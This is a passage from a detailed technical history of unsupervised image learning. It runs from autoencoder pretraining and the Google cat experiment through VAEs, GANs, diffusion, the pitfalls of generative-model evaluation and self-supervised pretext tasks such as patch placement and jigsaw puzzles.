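The other building block came from Bengio's group in Montreal. An ordinary autoencoder whose code has at least as many numbers as the input can simply learn to copy, which teaches it nothing about digits. In 2008 Pascal Vincent and colleagues prevented this by damaging the input. The training procedure sets a random selection of the pixels to zero, and the network has to restore the original image:

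x̂ = sigmoid(c + Wᵀ sigmoid(b + W C(x)))

Here C(x) is the damaged image, the inner sigmoid computes the code, and x̂ is the restored image. Wᵀ contains the same weights as W, used in the opposite direction. The loss compares x̂ with the undamaged x. If part of the stem of a 7 is missing, copying the input would leave the gap, so the network has to learn how pen strokes usually continue. Today we would call this self-supervised learning.

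### What pretraining did

By 2009 many experiments had shown that pretraining worked, but nobody was sure why. Erhan and colleagues used months of computing time to investigate. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, with and without pretraining, from up to 400 random starting points. The pretraining used the same digits as the supervised training, so any benefit came from better use of those digits, not extra images.

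Without pretraining, the error rose once a network had more than two hidden layers, and the researchers couldn't train networks with five layers at all. With pretraining, the error fell steadily up to four layers and varied much less from one starting point to the next, but it rose at five layers.

The simplest explanation was that pretraining just gives the weights a more suitable size. To test this, Erhan and colleagues took the weights of a pretrained network, recorded how they were distributed in each layer, and drew new random weights from the same distributions. The average errors on new digits were:

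| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, standard range | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random, same distribution as pretrained weights | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The right sizes achieved very little by themselves. Most of the benefit came from how the pretrained weights fitted together.

That left two explanations. If pretraining helps optimisation, pretrained networks should fit their training examples better. If it acts as regularisation, meaning that it keeps a network from fitting chance details of its training set, they should fit those examples no better, or even worse, but do better on new ones. On MNIST the evidence mostly favoured regularisation. Pretrained networks with two or three layers didn't necessarily fit the training digits better, but at the same level of training error they made fewer errors on new digits. Pretraining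 also harmed networks with very small layers, as we would expect if it constrains networks that already have little capacity. Standard penalties on large weights helped far less than pretraining did.

The results changed when Erhan and colleagues made the data almost unlimited by slightly deforming MNIST digits to generate millions of new ones. They trained some networks for 10 million supervised steps and others for 2.5 million pretraining steps followed by 7.5 million supervised ones. Ordinary regularisation loses its value as data accumulate, but the pretrained networks kept their advantage. A pretrained network with a single hidden layer also did better on the examples it had trained on, which points to better optimisation. This part of the study used only one random starting point, so its evidence is weaker than that of the MNIST experiments.

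Erhan and colleagues admitted that the two sets of results seemed to contradict each other. They suggested that the early steps of training push a network into a region of possible weights that it never leaves, and that pretraining selects a good region. Starting in a good region would limit overfitting when data are scarce and still matter when they are plentiful. They supported this explanation with their finding that pretraining made the finished network less sensitive to which examples came first in training.

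### Why researchers stopped using it

A year later, Bengio was a co-author of the paper that did most to make the method unnecessary. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, compared rectified linear units with units based on tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid. A rectified unit has a slope of exactly 1 whenever it is on, so the training signal doesn't fade as it passes through. The networks mostly had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the table shows their errors on four sets of images:

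| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Distorted characters | NORB toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, random start | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Tanh, pretrained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Rectified, random start | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Rectified, pretrained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Pretraining helped the tanh networks on all four sets. With rectified units it still helped on MNIST, but it made almost no difference on the two largest sets, the characters and the toys (NORB). Vinod Nair and Hinton had earlier found that pretraining with restricted Boltzmann machines improved rectified networks on NORB, so the matter wasn't completely settled.

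Pretraining also still helped when labels were scarce. When Glorot and colleagues hid most of the labels in NORB, a set of images of toys, pretraining helped rectified networks a great deal, and the advantage disappeared only as they restored the labels. They also trained networks to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.75 stars with pretraining and at least 0.83 without it.

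The other factors in AlexNet's success also made pretraining less necessary on large labelled datasets. Dropout and a million labelled photographs limited overfitting, and graphics processors made slow learning from a random start less of a problem. By December 2015, the checklist for training networks in Hinton and colleagues' tutorial included rectified units and dropout but not pretraining.

### One layer of k-means

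There was also doubt that pretraining many layers produced especially good features. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, replaced the stack with a single layer and trained it with k-means, a simple clustering method. They cut random patches of 6 by 6 pixels out of unlabelled images, evened out the brightness and contrast, and removed the correlations between pixels. They then used k-means to find 1,600 typical patches. The algorithm assigns every patch to the nearest typical one, moves each typical patch to the average of those assigned to it, and repeats both steps until little changes.

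To describe a new patch, the system measures its distance zₖ from each typical patch k and computes

fₖ = max(0, average distance − zₖ)

so that only typical patches closer than average count. The system does this at every position in the image and adds up the results in each quarter, which gives 6,400 numbers. A linear classifier then learns the categories from labelled images.

This system classified 79.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 97.2% of images in a version of the NORB dataset of toys. Both results beat all previously published ones, including those of deep networks. Coates and colleagues also tried autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines in the same system, and found that the number of features and how densely the system sampled the image could matter more than the learning method.

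Glorot and colleagues' pretrained deep networks, presented at the same conference, had an error rate of about half on the CIFAR-10 photographs, while Coates and colleagues' k-means method had an error rate of about a fifth. One likely reason is that the k-means method used the same 1,600 patches everywhere in the image, as a convolutional network does with its weights, while the deep networks had separate weights for each position. Using the same patches everywhere does not depend on unlabelled data. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the result left open whether larger images need deeper features.

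### The Google cat experiment

In a famous study from Google and Stanford, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato, Andrew Ng and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could develop a unit that detects faces from unlabeled images. They thought earlier unsupervised networks had learned little more than edges and blobs because the networks and data sets were too small.

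"Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) described an autoencoder trained on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, reduced to 200 by 200 pixels. The network had a billion adjustable weights, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time. It had three stages, each with three layers. The first layer of a stage looks for patterns in small regions, the second combines neighbouring responses so that small shifts matter less, and the third evens out the contrast. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and penalised having many combined responses active at once. All three stages were trained together, whereas the stacks of 2006 were trained one layer at a time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

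Le and colleagues then showed the network 37,000 labelled images, about a third of them faces, and looked for the unit whose response best separated faces from everything else. They did the same for cats and human bodies:

| | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| K-means | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
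| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The face unit also kept responding when a face changed size or position, or when the head turned somewhat. When the researchers removed frames with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best unit's accuracy was only 72.5%, so the network had learned from the faces in the videos.

These figures are biased upwards, however, because Le and colleagues used the same labelled images to choose the best unit and to measure its accuracy. The network had grouped faces together, but people needed labels to identify the unit that had done it. For cats, the best unit was only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no". A face detector did not necessarily require a billion weights either. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng used a simpler system,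 based on clustering, to get units that respond to faces.

The researchers also tested the network as a starting point for classifying ImageNet photographs. They pretrained it on both YouTube and ImageNet images, added a classifier and fine-tuned everything with labels. On the full collection of about 14 million photographs in 22,000 categories, it was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result and less than 0.005% for random guessing. But the same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights, without pretraining. Pretraining therefore accounted for only 2.2 of the 6.5 percentage points of improvement, and the rest came from the network and its supervised training. On an older version with 10,000 categories, pretraining raised the accuracy from 16.1% to 19.2%, which was enough to pass the previous record of 16.7%.

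AlexNet won the ImageNet competition later in 2012 without using unlabelled data, although its result isn't directly comparable with the Google network's, since the competition had only 1,000 categories. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wrote that the Google network had needed "a million CPU hours to discover just three objects". The number of hours is right, since 16,000 cores running for 72 hours make about 1.15 million CPU hours. The number of objects is less fair, because Le and colleagues reported testing only for faces, bodies and cats.

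Some researchers kept trying to scale up. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) trained a three-layer autoencoder with 15 billion weights on about 99 million Flickr images in eight days, using 98 machines with graphics processors. They called their results encouraging but preliminary.

### What the labels replaced

Most of this work used unlabelled data to find good starting weights for a network, which then learned its task from labels. This pretraining helped optimisation, and Erhan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST suggest that it also limited overfitting. Researchers no longer needed it for optimisation once rectified units let them start from random weights, and dropout and larger labelled datasets took over the role of limiting overfitting.

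The decline of pretraining is therefore poor evidence that models can learn little from unlabelled data. It shows only that researchers with a million labelled photographs had found easier ways to get the same benefits.

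## Generative models and the problem of measuring them

The restricted Boltzmann machines that researchers stacked for pretraining could also generate images of digits, and interest in generation outlasted interest in pretraining. A generative model of photographs models their distribution p(x), and a good one assigns a far higher probability to a plausible picture of a dog than to television static.

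A network that gives every image a score is easy to build, but turning the scores into probabilities requires dividing each one by the total score of all possible images. There are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits, so nobody can compute that total directly. Around 2015, researchers had four main ways of avoiding this calculation.

### Variational autoencoders

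Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assumed that every photograph x comes from a hidden code z, a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A network called the decoder computes p(x|z), the probability of the photograph given the code. The probability of the photograph is then an average over all codes, which is also too hard to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore estimates which codes could have produced this particular photograph. Its estimate is a distribution q(z|x), and training maximises

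L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder restores the photograph from codes drawn from the encoder's estimate. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far that estimate is from the standard normal distribution. If a number in the code has mean μ and standard deviation σ, it adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the divergence. An encoder that gives mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every photograph has zero divergence, but its codes contain no information about the photographs. Storing any detail increases the divergence. For example, a number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

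L can never exceed log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the photograph, so it is a lower bound on this log-likelihood. The gap between L and log p(x) is the error in the encoder's estimate. Because the codes are random, the training procedure normally could not calculate how a change in μ or σ affects the loss. Kingma and Welling made this possible by writing each code as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from outside the network.

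Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, noted that pictures from these models were often blurry. One reason is that a decoder trained on squared error averages over details the code leaves out. If the code doesn't specify whether the dog's collar is red or blue, the decoder minimizes its expected error by making the collar purple.

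### Adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, avoided computing probabilities of images altogether. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Their objective is

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

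The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise this quantity and the generator adjusts its own to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

If a picture is three times as likely among real photographs as among generated ones, the discriminator's best answer is 3/4. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the best answer is always 1/2, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that exact reproduction is the only optimum, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent any function. They acknowledged that the guarantee does not extend to real networks.

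Adversarial networks were difficult to train. Early on, the fakes are so obvious that small improvements hardly change log(1 − D(G(z))), and the generator gets almost no training signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained it to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. A generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator can also collapse, turning many different noise inputs into the same image. One convincing picture of a dog may fool the discriminator for a while, but it doesn't capture how dogs vary. There is also no direct way to calculate the probability that an adversarial network assigns to a particular photograph.

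### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model splits an image into a sequence of predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₁, x₂) …

Each factor is a probability distribution over the possible values of one pixel, so its probabilities are easy to add up, and the probability of the whole image can be computed exactly. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) had the network assign a probability to each of 256 separate values for each colour channel. Such a network can give the red and blue collars half the probability each and the purple collar none.

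The main drawback is slow generation, because the network has to produce values one after another, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 of them. Hinton and colleagues warned in their tutorial that errors can also compound in recurrent networks of this kind, because the network predicts each value from real earlier values during training but has to rely on its own output during generation. Applying the same design to words gives a language model.

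### Diffusion

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took their idea from statistical physics. They destroyed each image gradually by adding a little noise at every step:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds. After enough steps, only noise remains. The network learns to reverse the process one step at a time. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and applying these reverse steps.

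The steps have to be small so that the reverse of each one is also approximately a normal distribution, and the network only has to estimate its mean and variance. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues thus replaced one very hard problem with a long series of easier ones. As with variational autoencoders, training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

Their model set a record for likelihood on artificial images of overlapping circles. It also filled a 100-by-100-pixel hole in a photograph of tree bark, continuing a crack from the surrounding bark. But bark is a texture, and the method was still far from producing a convincing photograph of an arbitrary scene.

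### What the generators could draw

*DRAW* (Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues, 2015) introduced a variational autoencoder that works on an image in stages. At each step, the network looks at a small region and adds to a canvas, much as a person might draw a digit stroke by stroke. On black-and-white MNIST digits, its bound on the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 80.97 nats per image, compared with 87.40 for a version that processed the whole canvas at every step.

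The network also learned to generate house numbers from 54-by-54-pixel patches of about 231,000 photographs. Gregor and colleagues described the results as virtually indistinguishable from real images, but they reported no test with independent viewers. After training the network on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs, they called its pictures "somewhat blurry".

Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, used human judges to test their system, LAPGAN. It generates a tiny image, enlarges it, and uses another adversarial network to add the missing detail, repeating the last two steps until the image is full size. For CIFAR-10, the image grew from 8 to 14 to 28 pixels across. Fifteen volunteers made about 10,000 judgements of whether an image was real or generated, seeing each one for between a twentieth of a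 second and two seconds.

The volunteers mistook around 40% of the best version's images for real photographs, compared with at most 10% of those from an ordinary adversarial network. They judged over 90% of real photographs to be real. The best version received the class of each image, such as "dog" or "ship", during training and generation, so this famous result for generative models depended on labels. The images were also too small for many defects to be visible.

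When Denton and colleagues trained LAPGAN on a varied set of images 96 pixels wide, its pictures lost the clear shapes of objects. They got more convincing scenes at 64 by 64 pixels by training a separate model for each type of scene, such as towers or bedrooms. They started these scenes from real photographs shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, so the networks did not have to generate the overall layout.

Radford and colleagues made adversarial training more stable by trying many architectures and settling on a set of design rules for convolutional networks. One rule keeps the numbers inside most layers on a similar scale. Their system, DCGAN, learned from just over three million photographs of bedrooms and produced new ones of 64 by 64 pixels. After five passes through the data, the same noisy textures still appeared in several images, such as at the base of some beds. The researchers took this as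 a sign that the network had learned too little from the photographs rather than memorised them.

They also showed that the generator had learned something about the contents of a bedroom. They marked the windows in some generated pictures, identified the internal features that responded to windows, and switched those features off. The generator then mostly drew the same rooms without windows, often with other objects in their place.

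Generative models still could not handle large, varied images. In January 2016, van den Oord and colleagues reported likelihoods for ImageNet, which they believed nobody had done before, but they had to shrink its photographs to 32 or 64 pixels across. AlexNet had classified images 224 pixels across, which have about twelve times as many pixels as the 64-pixel versions.

Generative models were also only moderately useful for other tasks. Radford and colleagues trained DCGAN on ImageNet photographs without their labels, froze the discriminator, and used its features to train a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier was 82.8% accurate. K-means reached 80.6% with one layer and 82.0% with three, and a network trained to recognise distorted copies of the same image patch reached 84.3%. The supervised network in Rasmus and colleagues' ladder experiments reached about 91%, although the comparison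 is rough because the set-ups differ.

The features did better when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled house numbers, a classifier built on DCGAN's features had an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 28.9% for a network of the same design trained only on the labelled images.

### When the measures disagree

By 2015, researchers judged generative models by the likelihood they assigned to new images, by the appearance of the images they generated, and by their performance on downstream tasks. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

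Suppose p is an excellent model of photographs and q produces only noise. Now build a model that uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%. Someone who asks it for a hundred pictures will get about 99 frames of static. But for any real photograph x,

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log[0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

The combined model's log-likelihood is therefore at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, per image lower than the excellent model's. For the 32 by 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, this is about 0.0015 nats per pixel value, while the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats per image. The combined model and the excellent one would look almost the same in a table of likelihoods.

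Conversely, a program that stores its training photographs and shows them again with imperceptible noise will produce perfect pictures, but its likelihood on new photographs will be terrible because it gives them almost no probability. If q is this program instead of a source of noise, the combined model produces lifelike pictures 99% of the time, and its likelihood is again within 4.61 nats of the excellent model's.

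The model that mostly produces static could even be useful. Suppose someone gives it a real photograph and asks for the label or for some missing pixels. Its answer is a weighted average of the answers of p and q, and the weight on p is

α = 1 / (1 + 99 q(x)/p(x))

If p gives the photograph a log-likelihood only 10 nats higher than q does, α is about 99.5%. The difference is much greater in realistic cases, so the noise has almost no effect on the answer. The model may therefore be an excellent classifier even though it is terrible at generating images.

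Nobody would build such a model on purpose. Theis and colleagues also cited an earlier experiment in which models with higher likelihood were better at fooling human observers, but that experiment used small image patches and models trained with the same objective. Similar models may well rank in the same order on every measure, but in 2015 researchers were comparing models as different as adversarial networks and variational autoencoders.

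The choice of training objective also matters when a model is too simple to fit the data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round hump to data that formed several groups. Maximising likelihood gave a wide hump that covered all the groups and the empty space between them, because likelihood drops sharply when a model leaves out any real example. The objective that adversarial networks approximate in theory gave a narrow hump that fitted one group well and ignored the rest. This may help explain why likelihood-based models tended to produce vague images while adversarial networks tended to collapse, though Theis and colleagues cautioned that the objective used in practice can be very different from the theoretical one.

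One common score was plainly misleading. To estimate the likelihood of a model that couldn't report one, researchers generated typically 10,000 images, placed a small normal distribution around each, and calculated how probable the test images were under the sum. These are Parzen window estimates. Theis and colleagues compared them for MNIST digits, where higher scores are supposedly better:

| Source of the images | Score in nats |
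|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 |
| Diffusion model | 220 |
| Adversarial network | 225 |
| Real training digits | 243 |
| Typical digits found by k-means | 313 |

Ten thousand averaged digits produced by k-means scored higher than real digits on the Parzen window estimate of log-likelihood, even though a model that produces only those averages has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity. Goodfellow and colleagues had used this estimate while warning that it worked poorly for high-dimensional data. Denton and colleagues had used it during training to choose which version of their network to keep.

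Exact likelihoods could also mislead. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had to lower their first results for CIFAR-10 because the model had learned that pixel values are whole numbers. A model that treats pixel values as continuous between 0 and 255 can raise its score almost without limit by concentrating probability on the whole numbers, without learning anything about photographs. Adding random fractions to the pixel values prevents this.

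Even the usual check for copying was weak. Researchers displayed generated images next to the most similar training images, measuring similarity pixel by pixel. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a photograph by two pixels could be enough to make a different training image the closest match, so a program that stored slightly shifted copies could pass.

### From diffusion to today's generators

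In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel turned the diffusion model into a strong image generator with a simpler training task. The many small additions of noise combine into one:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The training program picks a photograph and a step at random and adds the corresponding amount of noise. The network sees the noisy image and predicts the noise, and the loss is

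‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

This is close to what Vincent and colleagues' denoising autoencoder did in 2008, except that one network learns to handle every level of noise, from faint grain to pure static. The method also avoids the total over all images, which is impossible to compute. At each noise level, the best prediction of the noise gives the direction in which log p(xₜ) rises fastest, and the total does not affect this direction because it is the same for every image. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had trained networks to estimate such directions in 2019.

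Ho and colleagues' loss leaves out weights that the exact likelihood bound requires. Their generated images were among the best of the time, but their likelihoods were not competitive, which fits the warning from Theis and colleagues. The 2015 work remains a reference point. *Beyond Equilibrium* (2025), which argues for basing generative modelling on non-equilibrium physics, cites it alongside the papers of 2019 and 2020.

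Later systems combined several of the designs of 2015. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, uses an autoencoder to compress a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as in the original. Diffusion then takes place in this smaller space. The autoencoder's training includes a penalty like the one in variational autoencoders and a discriminator that keeps its output sharp. Autoregressive generation is also still in use, including in the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025.

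OpenAI's Sora extended diffusion to videos of up to a minute in 2024, and Google's Veo 3 generated video with sound in 2025. By 2026, commercial products routinely generated detailed images of almost any subject and short, realistic videos, an enormous change from the 64-pixel-wide images of bedrooms generated around 2015. Realistic video does not establish that the models have learned physics. These systems are not purely unsupervised, because they learn from images and videos paired with text. As with LAPGAN, human-provided labels or descriptions make it easier to generate good images.

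### Measuring generators now

The problem of measurement has not gone away. For some years the most popular score was the Inception Score, which uses an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. It is

exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

where p(y|x) contains the classifier's probabilities for one generated image and p(y) is their average over all of them. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images fall into many classes. With 1,000 classes, the highest possible score is 1,000, and a program that stores one clear photograph of each class can in principle reach it. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) concluded that the score fails to provide useful guidance when comparing models.

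Its main successor, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares the features of real and generated images inside the same kind of classifier. If the features have means m and m′ and covariance matrices S and S′, the distance is

‖m − m′‖² + Tr(S + S′ − 2(SS′)^½)

A lower value is better. A generator that produces only one dog now does badly, because the features of its images vary too little. But a single number doesn't show whether a generator produces poor images or leaves out some kinds of image. Precision and recall separate the two problems. Precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the real variety the generator covers. Even so, *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) called visual inspection the most important test of image generators.

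*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) divides today's methods for evaluating generative models into statistical scores on held-out data, benchmarks of fixed tasks, and human feedback. Benchmarks leave it unclear how a model will do on other tasks, and human judgement is expensive. Compared with supervised learning, the evaluation of generative models is "still in the dark". Human judgement is a sensible test for someone who only wants attractive pictures, as Theis and colleagues already accepted, but it can't easily reveal whether a generator has copied its training data or what kinds of picture it never produces.

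### Generators as a source of representations

Generators now produce better images, but they have not become the standard source of image representations. A diffusion network has to recognise a good deal about an image to remove heavy noise from it, so it does learn useful features. But these features are spread over many layers and noise levels, and the loss also rewards the network for restoring fine texture such as fur and grass, which is an old objection to reconstruction as a training objective.

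Researchers who need general-purpose image features still mostly take them from networks trained to recognise images or match them with each other or with text. Image generators and the measures used to evaluate them also rely on such networks. The first versions of Stable Diffusion processed the user's prompt with part of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The Fréchet Inception distance usually depends on features learned from ImageNet's labels.

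## Image features learned without labels: the gap in 2015

In 2015 Doersch and colleagues tried a pretext task that didn't involve generating images. They trained a network to predict where one small patch of a photograph lay relative to another. They wrote that, "despite several decades of sustained effort", nobody had shown that unsupervised methods could extract useful information from large collections of full-sized photographs.

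### Placing patches

The idea came from research on language, where networks had learned useful representations of words by predicting the words around them. Predicting the pixels around an image patch is much harder, because the same object can look different in many ways. Doersch and colleagues therefore gave the network a multiple-choice question. The training program picks one patch at random and a second from one of the eight positions around it in a three-by-three grid, and the network has to choose which position the second patch came from. If one patch shows a cat's face and the other a pointed ear, anyone who knows what cats look like can tell that the ear belongs above the face. The researchers hoped that a network would likewise have to learn about objects and their parts to do well.

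Each patch goes through its own copy of a network much like AlexNet. Both copies have the same weights, so an ear gets the same representation whichever patch it is in. Only two layers near the top receive input from both patches, which leaves most of the work to the layers that process one patch at a time. Those are the layers the researchers wanted to reuse. The network produces a score sₖ for each of the eight positions and turns the scores into probabilities:

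pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₈))

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct position. A network that gives all eight positions the same probability has a loss of log 8, or about 2.08. Early attempts at training got stuck at that loss, with the top layers ignoring the patches. Doersch and colleagues solved this with batch normalisation, which forces the network's activations to vary from one example to the next.

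The network trained for about four weeks on one graphics processor, using the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs without their labels. On photographs from another collection, it chose the right position 38.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. People do about equally well, so many of the questions, such as how to arrange two patches of sky, are probably close to unanswerable. The network was no more accurate on its training photographs than on other ImageNet photographs, so it hadn't simply memorised the training set.

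The evidence that the task is mainly about objects was weaker. When the researchers took patches only from inside large, fully visible objects, accuracy was 39.2%, barely higher than without this restriction, although it reached 45.6% for cars. The network had apparently learned as much about the layout of scenes as about the parts of objects.

### What the features were worth

Doersch and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to detect objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with about 5,000 labelled photographs for training and another 5,000 for testing. A detector has to draw a box around every object from 20 classes, such as dogs, cars and bottles, and give each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn box closely enough.

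To grade the detector on dogs, researchers sort its "dog" boxes by confidence and work down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all the dogs that the detector has found so far. Average precision measures how well precision holds up as recall rises. Suppose there are three dogs, and the detector's boxes are right, wrong and right, so that it never finds the third dog. Its precision is 1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second. The missed dog counts as zero, so

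average precision = (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 ≈ 56%

The official formula for VOC 2007 reads off the precision at eleven fixed levels of recall, which gives 55% here. Mean average precision is the average over all 20 classes. The main results, in percent, were:

| Starting weights | All 20 classes | Cars | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.8 | 65.9 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Patch task | 46.3 | 70.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
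| ImageNet labels | 54.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 56.1 |

All three networks learned from the same VOC labels during fine-tuning and differed mainly in their starting weights. ImageNet labels added 14.4 points to the score from random weights. The patch task added 6.5, or about 45% as much. (This is slightly rough, because the network pretrained with labels had the standard AlexNet design, which scores 40.7 from random weights.)

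The patch task's benefit varied widely around the average. It provided almost 90% of the benefit of labels for cars, half for cats and only about a quarter for dogs. One likely reason is that many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. Training on those labels gives a network a lot of practice recognizing dogs, while the patch task doesn't specifically require it to distinguish them from other furry animals.

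Part of the gap came from how the networks' weights were scaled, not from what the networks had learned. Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues (2015), in *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out that two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to fine-tuning. With rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But the lower layer's training signal becomes ten times weaker and the upper layer's ten times stronger, so fine-tuning barely changes the lower layer. The researchers rescaled the weights so that all layers would learn at similar rates. In their tests, this raised the patch network's score from 46.6 to 51.1 without further pretraining.

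They also got surprisingly good results by setting the starting weights with k-means, the clustering method that Coates and colleagues had used, and then rescaling them. This took 54 seconds and used 160 photographs. The resulting network scored 45.6, only a point less than a network trained for four weeks on the patch task had scored before rescaling. Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may therefore have come from simple texture detectors and well-scaled weights. After rescaling, however, the patch network scored 5.5 points more than the k-means network, so it had learned more than simple texture detectors.

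Doersch and colleagues also spent about eight weeks training a network with the 16-layer VGG design. With rescaled weights, it scored 61.7, compared with 68.6 for the same design pretrained on labels and 42.4 for one that started from k-means. The patch task therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement over k-means that labels gave. The VGG network trained on the patch task also beat the smaller AlexNet-style network pretrained on ImageNet labels, which scored 56.5 after rescaling. This was an early sign that larger networks might benefit more from unlabelled photographs, though it rests on a single comparison.

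ImageNet labels gave almost no advantage on surface-normal estimation, the task of working out which way each visible surface faces. The average error was 38.6 degrees when starting from random weights, 33.2 after training on the patch task and 33.3 after training on ImageNet labels. The median error was slightly lower with the labels, at 20.8 degrees against 21.3. Doersch and colleagues suggested that ImageNet training does little to encourage learning about geometry, since the angle of a car wheel is largely irrelevant once the network has identified the car.

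### Shortcuts

A network can often solve a pretext task without learning anything useful. For example, if the edge of a table runs from one patch into the next, the network can line up the two ends without recognizing the table. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of about half a patch between neighbours and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels.

The camera lens also provided an unexpected clue to the patches' positions. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image is a little smaller than the red and blue parts, leaving faint green and magenta fringes that vary with distance and direction from the centre. A network that detects these fringes can locate each patch in the photograph and work out the patches' relative position without recognising any objects.

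The researchers discovered this when they searched for patches with similar representations and some matches had unrelated content but came from the same part of the frame. To confirm it, they trained another network to predict a patch's exact position. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, the typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

One remedy was to remove the colour difference that carries the information. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, the program calculates

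m = (2g − r − b) / 6

and then adds m to r and b and subtracts 2m from g. Green is now always the average of red and blue, so there is no difference between green and magenta left to detect. The error in predicting positions rose to 0.321, which suggests that this removed most of the clue. The other remedy was to keep only one of the three colours in each patch and replace the others with noise. Both gave similar detection scores.

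Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, measured how much damage shortcuts do. They cut a square from a photograph into nine tiles and shuffled them, and the network had to identify the arrangement from a fixed list. There are 362,880 possible arrangements, of which this experiment used 100. The researchers left random gaps between tiles, evened out the brightness and contrast of each tile, and shifted the colour channels slightly against each other. Then they removed these precautions one at a time:

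| Precautions | Puzzles solved | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 52.6 |
| No colour shifts | 89% | 51.1 |
| No evening out of brightness and contrast | 90% | 43.5 |
| No gaps | 98% | 47.7 |

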